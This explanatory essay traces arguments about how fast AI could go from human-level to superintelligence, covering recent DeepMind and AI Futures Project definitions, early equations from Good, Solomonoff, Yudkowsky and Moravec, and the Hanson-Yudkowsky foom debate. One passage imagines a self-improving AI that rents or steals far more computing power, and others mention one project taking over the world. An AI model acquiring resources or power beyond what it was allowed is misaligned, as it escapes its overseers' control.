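# From AGI to Superintelligence: Possible Routes and How Long the Step Would Take

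## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how the gap between them is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive work. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters call the period between the two the takeoff. People have argued since 1965 about how long it would last and whether superintelligence would come from one self-improving system, a large population of cooperating systems or something else. Many of these disputes are partly about definitions. Two forecasters can expect the same course of events but predict takeoffs of seven months and ten years, if they choose different systems to mark the start and end.

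### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). People have since applied it to so many kinds of system that some forecasters avoid it.

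*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, defines AGI fairly modestly, as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first system to meet this definition would be superhuman at much of what it does.

Even "median" is ambiguous, because it can refer to all adults or only to those with the relevant skill. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level on an earlier DeepMind scale. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that scale, which puts Competent at the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman above everyone. The two readings set very different standards for a task like drafting a contract,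 which the median lawyer does daily but the median adult cannot do.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to test whether an AI has reached the human level. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight. Testers would give the same unseen tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the share of people the AI outperforms in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone. Researchers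 can't yet measure the full set because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult, again across ten domains, and it does score models, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially weak spot. Those models are old now, but a single percentage is still a problem because an average can rise while one ability hardly improves. AI may therefore reach "median on most tasks" and "median on all ten faculties" years apart.

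### Three bars for superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. It could be one computer or a network of them. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he did not consider them intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

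Genewein and colleagues measure ASI against the kind of group that Bostrom left out: tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better than 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. Without the 2010 limit, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI only if a large group of human helpers would not improve its performance. They don't adopt it, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

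The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, again compares AI with individuals. It defines ASI as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The unit of distance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread in a population. To place an AI, the forecasters imagine drawing endless people from the process that produced the real population, find the AI's percentile among them, and convert that percentile into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the best people in a profession are 4 standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be another 8 above them, or 12 above the median. A normal curve puts fewer than one person in 10³² that high, so the definition uses a part of the scale that no real person is likely to reach.

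The choice of threshold affects which routes lead to superintelligence, as well as when it arrives. A system that outthinks every living chemist but runs in only a few copies would meet Bostrom's definition in chemistry, yet could still achieve less than thirty thousand chemists working for a decade. A million coordinated systems, none cleverer than a good chemist, might achieve more than those chemists. Genewein and colleagues would count the million as one ASI if they did as well in every other field. It is unclear whether the million would qualify under Bostrom's definition, because he counts a network of computers but not a company, and a fleet of AI workers resembles both.

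### Intelligence as a continuum

Genewein and colleagues do not think they need an exact line between AGI and ASI because of a formula that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The formula builds on an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a capable agent notices and changes its guess.

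The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's performance over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

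Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, gets a very low score because it receives a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it picks up at least some regularity in nearly every environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, has the maximum score by definition. Every other system scores lower, and nothing in the formula makes the human level a natural stopping place. On this view, AGI and ASI are two ranges on the same scale.

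Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, and an average over all computable worlds may not be the average that matters in this one. Genewein and colleagues concede both points and say they do not use the score literally. It supports the claim that there is plenty of room above human intelligence, but it does not show how far above ASI lies or how many years away it is.

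### The milestone ladder

The AI Futures Project largely replaces the term AGI with five narrower milestones. These are the stages of its simulation, and each has a test.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces the whole coding staff of an AI company | In a present-day company, on 5% of its computing power, it is as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI |
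| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research | It passes the AC test, and on 1% of the company's computing power its research taste equals that of a staff made up entirely of copies of the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Far better at AI research than anyone | It stands twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person stands above the median one |
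| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| ASI | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It can do the same 95% of jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional |

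Research taste, in the second row, is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It makes each experiment more useful, whereas coding skill lets a company run experiments faster.

The AC test is weaker than it first looks because it compares AI without coders to coders without AI, which leaves open whether the two together would do better still. In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the test is met if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The engineers at such a company might still do work worth their salaries.

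The milestones also differ in scope. AC, SAR and SIAR concern only AI research, while TED-AI and ASI concern nearly everything. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research skill to general skill very rough. None of the milestones corresponds to DeepMind's median-human AGI. TED-AI is much more demanding, and is closer to the expert-level system that Genewein and colleagues place somewhere between AGI and ASI.

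### Effective compute and recursive self-improvement

To estimate how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take, forecasters need a quantity whose growth they can measure. Most use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a company's effective compute triples without any new chips.

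Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Each year, algorithms have needed roughly a third as much computation as the year before to reach a fixed level of performance. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. At that pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

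The third factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. Investment may be the factor most likely to stop growing, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Even if it did stop, they estimate that the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

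We can't convert any of this directly into a takeoff time, because nobody knows how much more effective compute ASI would take than AGI. The trend would cover a factor of a thousand in three years and a factor of ten billion in ten. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed step for each tenfold increase.

The trend might not hold steady either. In recursive self-improvement, AI does some of the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Today's systems already do this in a weak form, writing code and training data for their successors under human direction. If AI did all of the research, each improvement might arrive sooner than the last, and an annual growth factor taken from the past decade would then be far too low. Progress could also slow, because new ideas get harder to find and even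 an AI that works nonstop has to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

### Two meanings of "balanced"

People who expect superintelligence to come from "balanced" AGI systems may mean that each system has an even profile of abilities, so that it is about as good at planning or reading a diagram as it is at mathematics. Or they may mean that power is spread evenly among many systems, so that none of them dominates. Neither implies the other, because a single well-rounded system could hold all the power, and power could also be spread widely across a market of narrow specialists.

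Researchers can measure how even a system's abilities are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call an uneven system jagged and score each of its abilities in standard deviations from the human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which put it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. It solved 41% of a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2%, which put it 1.02 below. The jaggedness index is the spread of these standardised scores, here 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91, mainly because the puzzle score rose. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

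In that calculation they cap every score at 3 standard deviations, so that one extreme strength cannot outweigh the rest. The cap makes the measure less useful for studying takeoff, because a system at 12 standard deviations would score the same as one at 3. The percentiles used by Burnell and colleagues stop distinguishing between systems at about the same point. Tests built on human samples can show when a system reaches the human range, but they stop measuring its progress soon after it passes that range.

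Morris and colleagues set a system's level of AGI by the standard it meets in every area, so a system at a low level can still be much better in some areas. AI research is likely to be one of them. It depends on a few skills, chiefly writing code and choosing and interpreting experiments, and earlier research that Morris and colleagues cite found engineering to be a major bottleneck in machine learning. Training on problems whose answers a program can check may improve those skills while others lag. A system could then be better than every human researcher at improving AI while still misreading social situations or failing visual puzzles that most adults solve. It would be a SAR, perhaps even a SIAR, before it was an AGI in the all-round sense.

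Research requires some minimum of memory and planning, which limits how uneven a research system's abilities can be. Current models are still uneven. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow among the feats of frontier AI, but list learning on the job and robust planning among the things that models still do badly. Morris and colleagues allow that this unevenness may be temporary, because a system good enough at research could repair its own weaknesses.

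### One trajectory, several gaps

The dates in this table are invented, and they describe a single imagined history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | AI reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks |
| January 2030 | AC |
| October 2030 | SAR |
| April 2031 | SIAR |
| September 2031 | AI passes the human median on the last of the ten faculties, social cognition |
| January 2032 | TED-AI |
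| August 2032 | ASI, by the AI Futures Project's definition |
| January 2039 | ASI, by Genewein and colleagues' definition |

The step from AGI to superintelligence takes ten years by the DeepMind report's two definitions. The step from TED-AI to the AI Futures Project's ASI takes seven months. If "AGI" means a system with no faculty below the human median, and a superintelligent AI researcher counts as superintelligence, then superintelligence arrives five months before AGI.

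The long wait between the last two rows of the table is the most debatable part of this history. In August 2032 the AI is already far better than any individual. To beat tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything, it may need to run an enormous number of copies, which takes chips and electricity. Some of the problems also require experiments on living things or large machines, which more thinking can't speed up. If chips were plentiful and few such experiments were needed, the last two rows could be within months of each other.

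## 1965 to 2007: the first arguments for a short gap

The best-known early argument for a short takeoff is only a few sentences long. The statistician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mainly about how brains work and how a machine might copy them. He had already made the same point in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. The argument has this form:

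1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same, and the gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument depends mostly on the second half of step 4, which is missing from his text. Step 3 follows easily. If people built the first machine and it is better at design than they are, it can design something they couldn't. But this guarantees only some improvement, however small. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20% more intelligent than itself, the successor manages only a 10% gain, the next 5%, and so on. The process never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 46% more intelligent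 than the first. If every generation instead gains 20%, the tenth successor is about six times as intelligent as the first machine, and later ones keep improving without limit.

Good had a separate reason to expect machines to pass quickly through the human range. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might take even a very good AI a long time to solve, and gave psychical research as the example.

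People have since tested step 4 against the record of computing. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, plotted chess programs' Elo ratings over more than thirty years and found almost a straight line, although hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity cites similar results for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. These findings count against Good's argument, but they depend on the scale used to measure progress. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chess ratings also don't measure how much more research a better machine gets done, which is the quantity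 step 4 concerns.

Good's argument also gives no timescale. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, Chalmers (2010) divides the gap into two steps. The first goes from the average human level to a machine more intelligent than anyone, and the second to a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He allows decades for each step, which he calls conservative, and thinks "within years" would also be reasonable.

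### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a longtime machine learning researcher, estimated the length of the gap in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his series of milestones, E is a machine about as good as a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science. F is machine capacity equal to that of the whole computer science community, which he put at several thousand people at most, and G is many times that capacity. He allowed about ten years from E to F, enough time to build ten thousand copies of the first machine.

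He used two equations for the step from F to G, in which c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines combined, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI computers. Both c and x start at 1.

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The human community had been halving the cost every four years, which makes A equal to ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Together the equations give:

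dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes growth hyperbolic. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and remaining finite on every date. If it grows in proportion to the square of its size, it grows four times as fast at twice the size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

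Solomonoff assumed that ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost $100 million by 2025, down from $100 billion in 1985, and that somebody would spend $10 million a year on them. That makes R 0.1, and the size of the community, c, reaches infinity after 11 years. With ten times the budget, this would take about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the budget, about 21. Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, passes ten times its original size at 9.8 years and a hundred times at 10.9, and reaches infinity six weeks later.

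He took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid. He least trusted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because so far that had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He thought hundredfold growth in 11 years was very likely, and that was enough to reach Milestone G.

Solomonoff's whole gap, from one human-level machine to a community a hundred times the size of ours, is therefore about 21 years. The feedback does little in the first ten, because one machine among thousands of human researchers hardly changes c. That decade is mostly spent waiting for hardware to become affordable. An AI company that trained a human-level system today would probably own enough chips to run thousands of copies at once, which would eliminate most of the ten years.

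These early writers did not sharply distinguish one system from many. Good expected machines to link up so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that a single large machine would accomplish far more than separate scientists with the same total capacity, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas scientists have to put their ideas into words. If he was right, counting machine researchers understates what they could achieve together.

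### A series that adds up to four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave a much simpler version in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI reaches the human level and takes over that work, it needs two years for the first doubling. The AI then runs twice as fast, so it gets through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

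2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The same sum works for other rates of shrinkage. Let D be the time the first doubling takes, and b the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The total time is T = D + bD + b²D + …, and everything after the first term is just b times the whole series. So T = D + bT, which gives:

T = D / (1 − b)

Yudkowsky's case has D = 2 and b = 0.5. The formula holds only when b is below 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. With a first doubling of two years, the times in years are:

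| b | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 1.1 | 31.9 | 114.5 | never |

In this table, the step to superintelligence takes from four years to more than a century, depending on b and on how many doublings the step needs. Nobody in this period had an estimate of b for AI research, though the AI Futures Project's forecasters and others have since tried to make one.

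In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the conditions under which computing power no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people do all the research at a steady pace, computing power doubles at regular intervals, as in an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens in the case he found most realistic, where people and computers both contribute. In that case, computing power becomes infinite exactly one doubling time of the old Moore's law after computers' contribution equals people's. If computing power had been doubling every two years, the gap would be two years.

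Moravec thought his first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He was surprised at how far he could weaken it and still get infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he showed that if growth is proportional to size raised to any power above 1, size reaches infinity at a finite date. The closer the power is to 1, the later that date. With a power of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (b = 0.5). With a power of 1.1, b is about 0.93, and a process whose first doubling takes two years needs 30 years to reach infinity. An explosion is therefore possible on quite weak assumptions, but it need not be fast.

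Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on similar equations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because he expected diminishing returns and wasted effort in coordinating more and more machines. Someone replying to Finney complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists later built models of AI research in which diminishing returns are the central question.

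### Where the series stops

No physical process could follow Yudkowsky's series to the end. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours, and the twenty-first about a minute. In that time, people or machines would have to design, manufacture and install faster chips.

Physical limits can limit the series in two ways. One is a ceiling on computer speed. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting speed, the AI would reach it about a day and a half short of four years, so a high ceiling hardly affects the length of the takeoff. The other is a minimum doubling time, because factories and experiments take time. If no doubling could take less than three months, growth would become exponential after the fourth doubling, and a thousandfold gain would take five and a quarter years and a millionfold gain seven and three-quarters. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend a hyperbolic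 curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

Eugene Leitl (1996) soon objected to the series itself in a reply on the extropians mailing list. He pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that bloated software was using up the gains, so a researcher with a new computer might not work any faster.

A deeper problem is that the series concerns only speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers avoids this problem by assuming that each generation is also 10% more intelligent. But his argument then needs the premise missing from Good's, because nothing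 guarantees that each generation will keep gaining 10%.

By 1998 Yudkowsky had replaced his smooth series with a threshold. His *Singularity Analysis*, published that year, describes an AI that rewrites its own code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent and so able to find further efficiencies. Below the threshold the gains die away and the AI gets stuck, while above it each gain leads to another. He expected the AI to get stuck somewhere below human level and then shoot past it. If it did stall at about human level, he thought it would break through within ten years. He was answering the philosopher Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but did not see why drastic superintelligence should follow at once. Yudkowsky acknowledged that both positions were guesses, and he now considers everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

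### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil on the dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He wrote that if people could build a machine equal to a human, something more intelligent would follow "shortly thereafter", but he gave no length for the gap. He also suspected that the software would be hard to get right, so that by the time it worked, the hardware would be well beyond a human brain. That would shorten the gap, because the first human-level program would have computing power to spare. His routes besides AI were networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than pure AI.

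Moravec first estimated when the hardware would be ready. In a chapter of his 1998 book, he estimated that the retina does the work of a computer running 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so he put it at 100 trillion instructions per second, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. Finney (1999) noted on the extropians list that Moravec was by then predicting human-level machines by 2040. In 1988 Moravec had written that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power before 2010. That earlier forecast covers only computing power, so the years between the two dates leave time to write the software. For the second stage, his equations gave a gap of about one doubling time.

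In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at around 2045, about sixteen years later. He based these dates on a curve that he fitted, in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, to a century of data on how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049.

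Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, so its growth rate also grows exponentially. On this curve, the price of a brain's worth of computing falls 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2037, and the next 100,000-fold improvement takes 12 years instead of 14. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink slowly enough that the values stay finite at every date. Kurzweil knew that slightly different equations would produce an infinity, but he rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite and a double exponential fitted the data.

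### One trend, two gaps

Kurzweil's estimate of sixteen years and Yudkowsky's of four both extrapolate from improvements in computers, but they treat the arrival of human-level AI differently. Kurzweil projects that computing power per dollar will rise about two-millionfold between 2029 and 2045, continuing a trend fitted to decades in which people did the research. In Yudkowsky's series, AI takes over the research once it reaches the human level, so the time needed for each later doubling depends on how fast the AI runs.

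The two arguments can be compared from the same starting point, 2029, when Kurzweil's curve has computing power doubling about every ten months. With D = 10 months and b = 0.5, the series in the formula ends after twenty months. A two-millionfold increase takes sixteen years under the hardware argument but less than two under the feedback argument. If b were 0.9, the same increase would take a little over seven years under the feedback argument.

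The sixteen-year estimate is too long if AI speeds up research at all, unless progress would otherwise have slowed. The twenty-month estimate is too short if chip factories can't keep up with the designs, or if research gets harder as it advances. Neither estimate includes better algorithms, which could run on the same chips and spread to every machine in days.

### The dates as they look in 2026

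In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted the singularity by 2021. All three dates have passed. Vinge's window ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is three years away.

The later dates look much more plausible than they did when Chalmers reviewed them. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because software was the bottleneck and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Genewein and colleagues now think AGI may come within the next decade or less. Their list of feats from 2026 includes translating a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Hardware trends were a better guide to the first stage than Chalmers expected, perhaps because the algorithms that worked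 could use enormous amounts of computing power.

That record is little evidence about the second stage. Kurzweil could be right about 2029 and still wrong about 2045 by a decade or more in either direction, because the first date depends on how much computing a human-level mind needs and the second on how much AI speeds up research. Between 1965 and 2007 no AI did useful research on AI, so nobody could have measured b.

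## 2008 to 2017: one self-improving system or many trading systems

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing about AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one project to leave everyone else behind by improving its own thinking. Hanson expected many systems to trade and copy each other's improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up and no single system would lead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" means very rapid self-improvement.

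Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it was worth preparing for. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular human brains, rather than hand-written programs.

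### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and why anyone should find a self-improving AI more plausible.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse to the public for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders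 and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better software helped the team but didn't improve the brains that designed it. He gave the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. If the man spends the interest, his total earnings still rise in a straight line, just slightly more steeply. They grow exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting the interest. In Yudkowsky's view, human science already makes roughly exponential progress with brains that never improve, so an AI that could also improve the researcher should progress much faster than exponentially.

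Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives the reinvestment equation as dy/dt = m × y, where y is the system's ability and m is the rate of return. He argued that such a loop would either peter out or explode, because a smooth takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader replied that m can take any value. At 7% a year, for example, the system's ability doubles about every ten years, so it neither peters out nor explodes. The reader was right about the equation. Yudkowsky's argument needs m to rise as the AI gets better, and the equation does not show that it will. He said himself that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

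He also had reasons, independent of the equation, to expect a jump. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the changes it has planned, but then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine.

### Hanson's fast economy

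Hanson thought feedback loops were too common to prove much. Cheaper transport lets people trade over larger areas, which allows more specialisation, including among the people who improve transport. Dozens of such loops run at once, but people use up the easiest improvements first, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. He compared Yudkowsky's forecast to the business plans of internet start-ups, which projected that sales would grow slowly for a while and then rise sharply.

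He still expected growth to speed up, however. He counted three large jumps in growth, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thought a fourth might come within a century. The transition would take several years, after which the world economy might double every week to month. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version, in which the transition lasts roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster. Both men therefore predicted enormous acceleration, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would happen inside one project.

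### Would the improvements spread?

Yudkowsky's main argument for a single winner was that AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs. In 2008, a developer could download examples for a program to learn from, but almost nobody bought knowledge that another program had already learned. An AI's improvements to itself would therefore stay within that AI and build on one another.

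Hanson replied that this described researchers, who like to start from scratch, better than it described industries. New technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard, which lets companies copy each other. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few basic design choices, from its content, the many smaller things it contains. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share that content, it is hard to see how one of them could get far ahead without finding a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

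He estimated that the AI would have to grow through about sixty doublings, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would take roughly a week, or one doubling every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, followed by a gain of a hundredfold to a millionfold before it mastered molecular manufacturing. He added that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Sixty doublings in two years would mean one every twelve days. That is a much less extreme claim, although no known technology has improved at anything like that rate.

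Both men were partly wrong about how AI would learn. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Large language models have come much closer to this than he expected, but they learn mostly from human writing, which fits his claim that an AI would need to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky expected an AI to need little data and to keep what it learned inside one project. Developers now routinely download a trained model and adapt it, and models with different designs can exchange information in English.

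He also doubted that many minds could substitute for a better one. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human but can't do a human's work. He argued that ten thousand researchers would achieve less in a year than a hundred would in a century. Solomonoff had similarly favoured one large machine over many separate scientists. The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about AI because chimpanzees, unlike AI systems, can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. The argument about researchers is stronger because some discoveries can't be made until earlier ones have been, however many people work on them.

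### What would have changed their minds

In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed three outcomes that his analysis ruled out:

- An AI improves itself up to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck.
- Programmers push an AI past that level, but it never understands its own workings well enough to take over the research, and its intelligence simply keeps rising smoothly.
- A large population of specialised AIs, none more capable overall than a person, trade skills and together produce an explosion that takes the form of faster economic growth.

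He added that if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, this would count somewhat against his view. Much of the progress since then fits that description fairly well, as people have trained each new model and no model has redesigned itself unaided.

Hanson asked for evidence of the rapid series of architectural insights that Yudkowsky's forecast required. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that his view could change if he saw examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system, especially evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He read the research as showing that language and culture had come from several modest changes to the brain. He thought intelligence depended on having many tools, none of them fully general.

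In 2017 DeepMind produced a possible example, AlphaGo Zero. This program for the board game Go used no human knowledge of the game and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. He argued that if Hanson were right, a single laboratory would have needed components from all over the industry and so should not have been able to get so far ahead. He also noted that the program had improved rapidly without redesigning itself.

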